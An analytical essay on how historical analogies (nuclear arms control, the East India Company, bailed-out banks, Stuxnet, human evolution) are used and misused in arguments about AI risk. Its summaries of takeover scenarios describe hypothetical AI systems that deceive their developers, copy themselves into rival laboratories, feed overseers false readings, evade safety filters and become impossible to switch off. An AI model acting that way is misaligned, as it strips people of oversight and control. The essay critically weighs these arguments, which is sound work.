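# Historical analogies in arguments about AI risk

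## What is a historical analogy, and how is it used in arguments about AI risk?

A historical analogy is an argument that a present or future case may turn out as a past case did because the two have similar features. People on both sides of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) risk use such analogies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, likens AI to nuclear technology because both have peaceful and hostile uses, and a failure of either may be catastrophic and irreversible. It concludes that AI governance should include outside audits and export controls. Skeptics of AI risk often cite the late 1960s, when prominent writers predicted that population growth would starve hundreds of millions of people within a decade or so. Harvests rose, and famine on that scale did not follow. These skeptics argue that warnings of an AI catastrophe will probably prove just as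 wrong.

Both arguments have the same parts. The source case is the past event used for comparison, such as the arrival of nuclear technology or the famine predictions. The target case is the situation the conclusion is about, here some development in AI. Shared features link the two, such as irreversible harm in the nuclear argument and alarmed experts extrapolating a trend in the famine argument. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. *Three Lenses* points out that fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. In the famine comparison, farmers already knew ways to raise yields, whereas nobody has a comparably proven method for controlling a machine more capable than its makers. Whether a difference counts as a disanalogy depends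 on the conclusion. For example, the fact that software has no physical bulk matters a great deal to whether inspectors could enforce limits on AI, but hardly at all to how much damage an AI system could do.

The source and the target of an analogy need not look alike. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements. The objection that a computer program is nothing like a bomb therefore matters only if the relation the argument depends on also fails to hold. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the claim that a reasoner carries over from source to target a "candidate inference". The match between the two cases suggests this claim but does not establish it.

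Analogies vary greatly in how much support they give a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes engineers who predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. Within certain limits this inference is as good as a proof, because equations of the same form govern both systems. The weakest analogies show only that a hypothesis is worth investigating. In an 1860 letter quoted in the encyclopedia, Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding (together with what was known of the struggle for existence) made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then set about testing the hypothesis against the facts. Historical analogies about AI are much closer to Darwin's case than to the engineers', because no shared equations connect sixteenth-century empires or Cold War treaties with future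 machines.

### Four uses of a past case

People use historical analogies to illustrate an idea, to prove that something is possible, to estimate how likely it is, or to draw a lesson for policy. Much of the disagreement about these analogies arises because people judge one use by the standard of another.

Illustration is the least demanding use of a historical analogy, because it only has to help the listener understand an idea without teaching them anything false. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found that some of them borrow concepts more than evidence. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. Under the proposal, states would hold back from racing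 to superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) because rivals could sabotage the infrastructure they need to build it. The Cold War comparison helps readers grasp the proposal quickly, but other evidence is needed to judge whether rivals really would be deterred.

An existence proof is a single real case showing that something can happen, without showing how often it does. Some writers use the Spanish conquests in this way. Small expeditions, with local allies, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, which shows that a small force can take control of a large society. The case bears on AI only if the events happened as described and an AI system could also use whatever made them possible. If both conditions hold, one case is enough, even if most invasions fail. But it doesn't show that an AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over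 humanity's future against human wishes) is likely, so someone who thinks a takeover is possible but improbable can accept the argument without changing their view.

Estimating a likelihood from history takes more than one case. The reasoner has to assign AI to a reference class, a set of past cases, and work out the base rate, the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. A sceptic might list technologies that people once feared would end civilisation, note that none did, and conclude that the danger from AI is small. This works only if the sceptic has enough cases, chose them by a rule that ignores how they ended, and can say why AI belongs with them. The argument is also open to a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases enter the record for reasons linked to their outcome, because nobody would be left to compile the list if a technology had ended civilisation.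 People who argue from the history of nuclear weapons have only one case, which is too few to give a frequency. Hatz notes that scholars of early nuclear governance themselves raise this "n=1 problem".

To draw a policy lesson, we need to know why a past policy worked or failed, and whether the same causes would operate again. The favourite example is an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Many of the analysts in Hatz's review doubt that this model would work for AI, because inspectors can track uranium far more easily than fast-changing software. Hatz replies that finding out which nuclear policies would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but people who propose such an agency are hoping to learn what would work.

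Arguments often combine these uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for using nuclear arms control as its main model: the dangers are of comparable size, the Cold War left the fullest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. The record of agreements is evidence about policy. The shared intuitions make the comparison quick to explain, but they give no reason to expect that a treaty would hold. The paper grants that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly and says that it puts clarity ahead of precision. That choice is sensible when the analogy only illustrates a point, but it is riskier when the analogy is the basis for a treaty.

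Students of foreign policy also distinguish analogies that help someone make a decision from analogies that justify one. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, recalls that during the Suez crisis of 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower that Nasser's seizure of the canal resembled Hitler's opening moves. Mumford argues that since 2001 people have increasingly used analogies to justify decisions rather than to make them, as when supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler and opponents compared Iraq to Vietnam. A speaker's motive does not make a comparison false, but it is a reason to ask which other cases the speaker passed over.

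### Metaphors, parables and base rates

Historical analogies are related to several other kinds of comparison, including metaphors. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), written for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common. An analogy, in the strict sense, also explains or predicts. "AI is a tool" is a metaphor. It directs attention to the person using the tool, who is presumably responsible, but it doesn't refer to any event, so there is no outcome to check.

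The phrase "AI race" can be read as a metaphor or as a historical analogy. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) repeats a worry from earlier work that the metaphor makes speed seem most important and draws attention away from safety. Read as a historical analogy, the phrase compares competition in AI to the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and facts can count against that comparison. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon.

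A fictional parable has a plot and an outcome, but its author chose both. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Writers on AI like the story because it shows a wish granted literally, with ruinous results. It illustrates the idea well but cannot prove that such things happen, because the events are invented. A historian also selects and arranges events, but cannot change how they turned out.

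An analogy usually offers one case and a mechanism, whereas a base rate gives the frequency of an outcome across many cases without needing to explain how any of them came about. Someone may know exactly how one conquest succeeded without knowing how many other expeditions sank, starved or turned back.

### The abstract argument

Historical analogies about AI risk usually appear beside an argument that mentions no past events, which the following sections call the abstract argument. A capable system may have almost any goal, because skill in reaching goals does not determine which goals a system has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and a system that has been switched off can reach hardly any of them. Systems with very different final goals would therefore have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown,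 which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. If developers build a superintelligence that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, it would have reason to resist correction and take control of things that people need. It might well succeed because it would be so much more capable than people.

People use history either to support this reasoning or to replace it. As support, history is mostly relevant to the final step, from a large advantage to actual control, because many groups in the past have made that step. It is much less relevant to the opening claim, because all past conquerors were human, with recognisably human wants, and so are poor evidence about the range of goals a machine might have. Writers who use history as a replacement can leave that claim out and argue only that trouble tends to follow when a much stronger party's interests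 clash with those of a weaker one. Readers then have to accept less about machine minds, but the writer still has to explain where the clash of interests would come from.

### How comparisons shape technology and law

Most comparisons for AI are not historical. Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI, without claiming to be exhaustive, and sorted them into five categories by the aspect of AI they highlight.

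| Category | Some of the comparisons | What one of them brings to a policymaker's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Essence (what AI is) | brain, alien, black box, trick | Black box: opacity and weak accountability |
| Operation (how AI works) | agent, evolutionary process, autocomplete | Agent: how the system responds to incentives and goals |
| Relation (how people stand towards AI) | tool, animal, slave, our creation | Tool: reliability and engineering |
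| Function (how people use AI) | companion, judge, nuclear weapons, electricity | Nuclear weapons: races between states and proliferation |
| Impact (unintended effects) | pollutant, revolutionary technology | Revolutionary technology: change on the scale of the industrial revolution |

The historical entries fall mainly under function and impact, and nearly all refer to technologies. The list of comparisons that policymakers and scholars commonly use includes no conquests, so it only partly overlaps with the cases people cite when arguing that AI could take over.

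Maas argues that such comparisons have influence at five stages. They can affect innovation. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 model. They affect which disciplines study a technology, as when comparisons between software code and legal text led lawyers to study code. They also help to set the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries gained support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, though the same approach has been less effective against "killer robots". During policymaking, they make some problems more prominent and obscure others. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, for example, influenced the early debate on nanotechnology.

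The last stage is legislation and the courts, where the choice of comparison can decide who pays. Artists suing the makers of image generators have described the systems as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, which would suggest infringement. Others have responded by comparing a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture but keeps no copy, which would suggest that copyright law allows the training.

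Most of this evidence comes from case histories, which make it hard to separate the effect of a comparison from the interests of the people who chose it. The experimental evidence cited in LawAI's review shows a real but limited effect. In a 2011 study, participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, but a majority in both groups still favoured law and order.

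### What research since 2025 has found

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like", and sorted the usable answers into 20 dominant metaphors. Tools and brains were the most common at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%; thieves came last at 0.5%. None of the 20 groups consists of historical comparisons, although one respondent compared AI to the arrival of smartphones, saying it was impressive at first but would probably make everyone lazier. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more frequent and the warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%, while their implied competence fell by 8%. People's metaphors also helped predict how much they trusted AI, even after accounting for age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI. This is a correlation, and people who already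 trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors. The answers also predate the far more capable systems of 2026.

An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants articles about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the software in human terms. Another group read excerpts warning of catastrophe, including one that said AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 815 people analysed answered questions before and after reading. With both technologies pooled, the data favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

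The 97 people who read the warnings came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. For the view of society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison, which was one passage among several pages of alarming material, because no matched group read the same warnings without it.

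Such studies are hard to compare because researchers do not agree on what they are counting. Stone argues that terms such as "frame" mean different things in different fields, and proposes a common list of 49 frames, drawn from 685 metaphors in an existing database and checked against 82 earlier studies. The list gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but it has not yet been shown to improve their findings.

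Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of mostly 2025 papers, reports plenty of work on education, medicine and the media but no academic metaphor analysis of AI safety terms such as "guardrails" and "alignment". Hatz's review fills part of this gap for historical comparisons, but it covers only the nuclear case and excludes works that make no recommendation for governance or risk reduction. It therefore omits comparisons used only to argue that AI is or is not dangerous.

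## Why argue from history instead of from unlimited machine minds?

To follow the abstract argument, people have to reason about a mind that nobody has met and whose abilities have no stated limit, and many give up at that point. People who prefer to argue from history think past events are easier for listeners to reason about. A listener doesn't have to guess what a trading company could do to an empire, because the events are known to have happened. The listener can also follow how the company gained power, and a historian who knows nothing about AI can check the account.

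Two comments on an AI forum suggest why this approach appeals to newcomers. A reader in China with no technical background wrote that the "paper clip theory", a thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paper clips, seemed otherworldly. The reader could easily picture an AI cutting off communications, finance and supplies, because a firewall already limited what they could do online. Another lay reader warned that stories about nanobots and engineered viruses may further alienate people who doubt that an AI could or would use them, and suggested pointing to the existing weak points of industrial societies. Both readers chose to comment, and two comments from one forum don't show how well the argument persuades people in general.

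*The historical parallels preliminary reflection*, which proposes a research agenda on past technological change, gives a different reason for using history. It argues that people with technical training dominate the discussion of AI safety and that a good researcher may be a poor strategist, so ignoring history leaves a blind spot. That is a good reason to consult the past, but each parallel still has to be checked.

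### Miller's catalogue of precedents

The economist James Miller argues from history in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026). He worries that people can easily dismiss warnings about superintelligence as fearmongering because no superintelligence has ever existed. He therefore pairs each of thirteen ways it could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. He gives about a hundred precedents, some from biology.

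| Failure mode | What goes wrong | One of Miller's precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry | A far more capable party makes choices that others cannot contest | The East India Company |
| Instrumental convergence | Groups with different aims all seek power | Revolutions in Russia, Cuba and Iran |
| Untrustworthy mercenaries | A ruler arms a force that he cannot control | Rome's Praetorian Guard |
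| Reward hacking | A measure improves while the thing it stood for gets worse | Milk laced with melamine to pass protein tests |
| Speed | Events outrun human supervision | The 2010 "flash crash" in American shares |
| Value rewrite | People come to want what serves the manipulator | Slot machines |
| Racing to the bottom | Competition punishes restraint | Doping in sport |
| Extractive systems | Profitable cruelty becomes hard to dismantle | Forced labour in the Congo Free State |
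| Externalities | A few people gain while everyone bears the risk | Leaded petrol |
| Collective decisions | Leaders press on with a course they expect to end badly | The mobilisations of July 1914 |
| Selection for deception | Inspection favours whoever evades it best | Volkswagen's emissions software |
| Entrenchment | Dependence makes a flawed system too costly to remove | Banks "too big to fail" |
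| Value drift | An institution abandons its founders' aims | Harvard College, founded to train Puritan ministers |

One of Miller's cases is the East India Company, which began in 1600 as a chartered trading firm. In his account, it gained power over Indian states through military victories, alliances, subsidies and rights to collect tax, and was in effect running a state long before Britain formally ruled India. He argues that AI systems that people introduce to manage logistics, trade or finance could likewise gain control without a coup, if they came to handle the information, resources and enforcement that a society relies on.

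Because the case is historical, readers can check it and find that the Company's rise included something very like a coup. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with help from conspirators at his court, and installed one of them in his place. The case is therefore good evidence that an organisation with commercial aims can end up governing, but weaker evidence that it can do so quietly. Parliament, a stronger authority, began to restrict the Company in 1773 and ended its rule in 1858, although power then passed to the British Crown rather than back to Indians. If an AI system took control, by contrast, there might be no stronger authority to intervene.

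The bank example depends much less on anyone being clever. AI safety researchers call a system "corrigible" if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. Miller describes a failure in which the system doesn't resist, but its operators still keep it running because disconnecting it would do too much harm. Large banks are central to payments, credit and government debt. Regulators have the legal power to close one, but its collapse could freeze credit and cause a deep recession, so they bail it out and its risky practices continue.

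The 2008 financial crisis showed what regulators feared. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, credit markets seized up, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Congress later required the largest banks to plan for their own orderly failure, which suggests that governments can reduce this kind of dependence by preparing for it. Miller concludes that a deeply embedded AI system could be switched off in theory but not in practice. An earlier project on how policymakers might handle human-level AI drew a milder conclusion from the same crisis. After what it called a shallow investigation, it found "some small reason" for concern that they would handle it unwisely.

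The Border Gateway Protocol, the third case, is the set of rules networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic. It dates from 1989, and its designers assumed that the participants could trust one another, so it has no built-in security. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally diverted much of the site's traffic from the rest of the world, making YouTube unavailable for about two hours. Engineers can't shut the protocol down and replace it, because the internet would stop working, so they add partial fixes while it runs. Miller suggests that an AI system handling communication and authentication could become just as hard to remove, even if everyone knew it was unsound.

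The protocol has no goals and does nothing to protect itself, so it is clear evidence that dependence alone can keep a flawed system in place, but it is not evidence about a system that works against its operators. People have also lived with the protocol for more than 35 years, and its faults have caused outages, not a catastrophe. Still, the banks and the protocol help Miller in a way that the abstract argument doesn't, because a sceptic who doubts that a computer program would fight to stay switched on need only accept that people hesitate to turn off things they need.

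### How well does the catalogue hold up?

Miller collected cases that ended badly, so readers can't learn from them how often a weaker party holds off a stronger one, or how often people replace a dangerous system in time. In the comments on *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, he agreed that including successful defences would have made the article stronger.

Miller's examples already include a few successful defences, although he tells them as warnings. A coalition of states eventually removed Napoleon. Carthage survived the revolt of its unpaid mercenaries. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the Ottoman infantry corps, in 1826, after they had killed one reforming sultan and blocked another. All these victories involved heavy losses, which supports Miller's case for caution, but a longer list might show what made defence possible. A commenter on *Can we know what to do about AI?*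 (2013), which introduced a series of historical case studies, similarly argued that systematic differences between successes and failures could be interesting, even though the ratio between them is "almost meaningless" when cases are known because of their foresight or impact. Another participant thought "meaningless" was too strong. Even if the first commenter was right, a list that included both outcomes would be more useful than a list of disasters.

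Most of Miller's paragraphs end by drawing a conclusion about superintelligence from a past event, and some of these conclusions go much further than others. The one drawn from the Border Gateway Protocol stays close to the event and is hedged. Miller uses the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940, to conclude without hedging that a superintelligent system faced with a safety filter "will not give up its objective" and will look for a route that nobody is watching. The campaign shows that a determined enemy may do this, but it doesn't show that an AI system would be an enemy, which is the point in dispute.

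Miller also infers too much from Knight Capital, a trading firm where faulty software cost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 while staff tried to find the cause. He says the episode invalidates the assumption that human supervisors can reliably intervene in algorithmic processes. One failure shows that they sometimes can't, but estimating their reliability would also require counting the times they could. Miller partly answers such complaints in his conclusion, where he calls the examples "rough coordinates on a map" and says superintelligence won't replay any of them exactly. That is a reasonable claim to make in a catalogue of examples, but it doesn't justify the word "will".

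Miller also says that he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI and couldn't have written it otherwise. He considers this significant because a current system helped to make the case against its own successors. It does show that AI can write fluently about history, but language models can produce convincing errors, so the history still needs checking. This is difficult because most of the essay's fifteen references are to works on AI safety or general theory. Only three document particular precedents: an official report on the flash crash and two press articles about drug use by technology executives. Readers have to find their own sources to check the claims about the Mamluks or the Franciscans. Miller also states as fact that Soviet factories met quotas set by weight by making a few enormous, useless nails. The giant nail is best known from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*,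 which is poor evidence that any factory made one.

Miller's essay was popular on LessWrong, a forum where many people already worry about AI. One reader planned to use it as a "go-to reference" when asked how an AI could actually take over, and the site's audio feed of curated and highly rated posts included it. This reception isn't evidence that the essay persuades sceptics, who were the people most likely to call it fearmongering.

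### A parable instead of a precedent

Fiction can also help people picture a mind far beyond their own. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky puts humans in the role of the AI. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to change in brightness one night. The changes are a message from slower-witted beings in another universe, who are running the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans work out the physics of that other universe, hide how clever they are, and escape.

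An animated version, posted by a forum user called Writer (2024) under the same title, gives figures. Each flicker carries one bit, and a complete picture has 256 rows, 512 columns and 32 bits per cell, or about 4.2 million bits, which take seven weeks to arrive at roughly one per second. Each bit can at most halve a scientist's uncertainty, so the nearly 17 million bits in four pictures could in principle pick out one theory from 2 to the power of 17 million equally likely ones. The story's scientists come nowhere near that limit, but they assume that the laws are simple, and after forty years they can predict the fifth picture almost exactly. They later gain access to the aliens' internet. A million years of human work takes barely three hours of the aliens' time, so the aliens never notice what is happening.

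In the comments, a user named titotal called this a fun story and "a really bad analogy for AI risk". The humans in the story have a universe's worth of computation and can run physical experiments, whereas an AI system has only the resources people give it. To get more, it would first have to achieve part of the takeover that the story is meant to explain. Titotal also pointed out that weaker AI systems will come before any superintelligence and others will exist alongside it, so people will probably see warning signs, which the aliens in the story don't get before they meet humanity.

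Other commenters defended the story but claimed less for it. One said that no analogy is strong enough to support a conclusion, and that stories should help people build a general model to apply to new situations. Another accepted that the analogy is poor but called it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" (a thought experiment that makes a point intuitive) for the claim that a very superhuman misaligned system would be a serious problem. That seems right. The story conveys what it would be like to face an opponent who thinks billions of times faster, but it can't show that an AI system would gain such an advantage.

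The parable also relies on claims that can't be checked against a past event, a problem that arguing from history was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could infer laws of physics from very little video of a falling apple. One forum user called this "between deeply magical and utter nonsense", while another thought the feat barely superhuman. A third pointed out that a falling rock looks the same whichever species films it, so the video can't reveal the psychology of the species behind the camera. Counting the bits in the video obscures this limit, because extra bits help only if the rival theories predict different pictures. People can argue about such claims indefinitely, whereas people who disagree about how the East India Company took Bengal can check the archives.

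### Arguing without superhuman feats

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, tries to describe an AI takeover without any miraculous technology. Skynet is the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet was a real computer worm that made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran wreck themselves while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Several prominent sceptics, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had doubted that an AI could physically destroy humanity. A common reply was that it could pay people to mix proteins that would assemble into tiny machines. The essay argues that an AI wouldn't need such machines, because drones, cyberattacks, robots and viruses would be enough.

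In the essay's scenario, an AI company relies on an advisory system that it doesn't understand. The system persuades the company to keep it secret, supplies a stream of technical advances, and plants copies of itself in rival laboratories' systems. Companies and armies then adopt robots on its advice because they fear falling behind. Once machines can run the economy, the system shows human experts false information, as Stuxnet did, and attacks. The essay says that automating the economy is the hard part and that killing people would be easy after that. It also says that people have cut chimpanzee numbers by 80% in about a century, mainly through habitat loss, poaching and disease, without planning to exterminate them and even though killing them is illegal.

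This account is easier to follow than a story about nanotechnology, but it assumes almost as much. It assumes that a superhuman AI already wants to disempower humanity and can take over every major laboratory unnoticed, which would be an extraordinary feat. Stuxnet, by comparison, deceived the operators of only one plant, and did so on behalf of the people who built it. One commenter objected that if the AI needs factories, drones and laboratories to do harm, people could regulate those rather than intelligence, and a friendly AI might stop a hostile one. Another suggested that an engineered virus would be a more believable weapon. A third replied that virologists can't reliably design one to order, because living things behave in unexpected ways and each change needs testing. One advantage of replacing exotic methods with ordinary ones is that it makes a scenario more open to this kind of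 criticism.

Another comment distinguished forecasting from "exploratory engineering", which works out what would be possible under stated assumptions, even ones almost nobody expects to hold. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is more convincing as exploratory engineering than as a forecast, because it describes one route by which a superhuman AI might win but gives little reason to think events will follow it.

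### History and parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares combine these methods in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training methods like today's would produce AI systems with preferences very unlike ours, and that once such systems became more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Parts of the book are fiction, including a long story about an AI called Sable. Other parts use real events, including the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, which shows what can happen when engineers manage a fast, self-amplifying process with little margin for error.

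The book's most important comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories. By analogy, training may give an AI system desires that match its developers' aims only under the conditions of training. Miller makes the same argument from contraception. Unlike conquests, evolution is a real case of a process producing minds whose goals differ from what the process selected for. But it is only one case, and natural selection had no foresight, while developers can test a model and retrain it.

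Critics complained that the book leans too heavily on such comparisons. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that its argument is closer to an extended metaphor, with no clearly stated premises and no theory that data could refute. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, answered a similar complaint in another discussion. He warned against relying on what one can imagine, and said that predictions about deception, hacking and unintended drives by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, are coming true in current machines. If he is right, those observations are better evidence about machine goals than any parable, although a supporter who lists successful predictions should also list the failed ones. Another forum member was convinced by the argument as a whole but thought the book did not present it particularly well, and wanted critics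 to answer the best version of it.

One reader also objected to the book's proposal for a worldwide halt on historical grounds, arguing that nuclear arms control is a bad precedent because the great powers built large arsenals before they agreed to limit them. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to give up superintelligence before any of them has it. The objection is about whether states would agree to a halt, not whether superintelligence is dangerous.

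### Does history set a lower bound?

If the danger of superintelligence comes from abilities that no human has ever had, familiar cases may make it look too small and mislead people about its source. Someone who thinks of a superintelligence as a more talented Napoleon may expect a large enough coalition to beat it. One forum user explained misaligned AI to their father, who concluded that powerful tools are risky in the hands of people with different values, and didn't consider this an existential threat. He understood better after hearing that road builders don't hate the ants whose hill is in their way but simply don't care about them. Stories of conquerors and fraudsters could easily reinforce his first interpretation, because the villains in them are people.

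Some critics would use far fewer analogies of any kind. One argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that analogies give people false ideas about future AI, even when the speaker doesn't intend it, and that detailed arguments about the systems themselves would be better. Another user replied that the critic had used an analogy for future AI only two paragraphs earlier. Machines that don't yet exist are hard to discuss without comparing them to something, and naming a historical precedent at least lets the listener see what the comparison is.

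Defenders of historical arguments can answer that past cases are only meant to set a lower bound on the danger, so it doesn't matter that they understate it. If people with modest advantages took over whole societies, a system with much greater advantages could do at least as much. Miller reasons this way about the conquistadors, and he calls the Nazi camps "a concrete lower bound on how bad a future could be" under a powerful system that accepted vast suffering.

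The inference is sound only under certain conditions. Suppose a takeover depends on planning, physical force, supplies and knowledge of the opponent. An AI system that matched the historical actor in all four, and faced defences no better than those of the past, could do at least what that actor did. If it was far ahead in planning but had no soldiers or supplies, the past case would set no minimum on what the system could do until someone had shown that planning could make up for the rest. Like any existence proof, the past case also doesn't show how likely a takeover is.

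Even where these conditions hold, the minimum is well short of the book's conclusion. Bengal came under foreign rule and taxpayers rescued banks, but humanity survived both. History can persuade a sceptic that people lose control of powerful organisations and can't always get it back. To argue for extinction, the speaker also has to explain what a superintelligence would want and what it could do that no conqueror could. Listeners found those claims hard to accept in the abstract argument.

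## When does a past case support a claim about AI?

A past case supports a claim about AI only if whatever caused the outcome then could also operate now. Every argument from precedent depends on this, including the lower-bound argument. Philosophers have studied the requirement mostly through analogies in science, but one of the oldest examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is historical. Aristotle imagined someone arguing that Athens should not fight its neighbours, the Thebans, because the Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, had harmed Thebes.

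The argument depends on an unstated rule. The speaker infers from one war that fighting neighbours is harmful, then applies that rule to Athens. Inferring the rule from a single war is risky, though applying it is simple logic. A speaker who could prove the rule another way would not need to mention the Phocians. Someone who argues from the fall of an empire to the danger of AI relies on a similar unstated rule, perhaps that much more capable groups end up ruling less capable ones. Once the speaker states the rule, a listener can ask what supports it besides that one case.

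### Similarities and causes

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no agreed way to count properties. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they share a further one is 0.9, but that ratio depends on how finely someone divides the properties up. The people arguing also choose what to count, so advocates list similarities while critics list differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do.

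Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed setting out an analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations match an item in one column with an item in the other. Vertical relations connect the items within a column, usually as cause and effect. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. These horizontal matches are correct, but they support Reid's conclusion only to the extent that there is also a vertical relation, meaning that features such as having a moon or turning on an axis help make a planet habitable.

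Hesse set three conditions for a good analogical argument in science. The two cases must have observable similarities. Those similarities must be causally related to the outcome in the source case. And the target case must not be known to lack the properties and causes that were essential in the source case.

These conditions are helpful but too strict, according to the encyclopedia. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was reasonable even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction. Franklin could also test his prediction, and his note ends "Let the experiment be made." People who compare AI with a conquered empire cannot safely test their predictions, so they need a known cause more than he did.

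Paul Bartha, another philosopher, reduced the requirements to two. The first, "prior association", is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome. Working out this connection shows which features were critical. The second, "potential for generalization", is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. An argument fails this requirement if a critical feature is known to be missing there. Even striking differences don't matter if they involve only features that played no part in the outcome.

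A similarity can count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, like Antarctica. It was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which would have made it less like Antarctica but more likely to support life, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, if a historical invader won despite having few supplies, an AI system with plenty of supplies would resemble the invader less but have a better chance of winning.

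An analogy that passes both of Bartha's tests shows that a hypothesis is worth investigating, not that it is probable. The tests also can't be applied mechanically. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme separates good analogies from bad ones. People have to examine the facts of each case, and they often disagree about what those facts are.

### Human evolution and AI training

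The comparison between human evolution and AI training shows how hard it can be to tell whether a past case supports a claim about AI. People use the comparison to support one conclusion about an AI system's goals and another about its abilities. AI training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's weights, each in a direction that improves the network's score on some measure.

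| | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection changes the mix of genes over generations | Gradient descent changes weights over many steps |
| What the process favours | Genes that leave more copies | Outputs that score well |
| What the process builds | Brains that learn during a lifetime | A trained network |
| Conclusion about goals | People want many things besides descendants | An AI system may want something its developers did not intend |
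| Conclusion about abilities | Human abilities grew enormously in a short stretch of evolutionary time | An AI system's abilities may leap within a short stretch of training |

The first three rows are similarities between the two cases. Whether they support the last two rows depends on whether the causes that shaped human goals and abilities also operate in AI training.

The conclusion about abilities is part of a scenario called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that something like this happened to humans but argues that the cause does not apply to AI. In his account, almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, because only genes reach the next generation, and natural selection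 changes those slowly. Humans overcame this by passing on knowledge through culture.

Pope estimates that culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if only one ten-thousandth of what a brain learns reaches the next generation. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, during which natural selection takes one step. It also treats a brain update as equal in value to a step of natural selection, though Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. On this account, human abilities rose sharply because people began to pass on some of the vast amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

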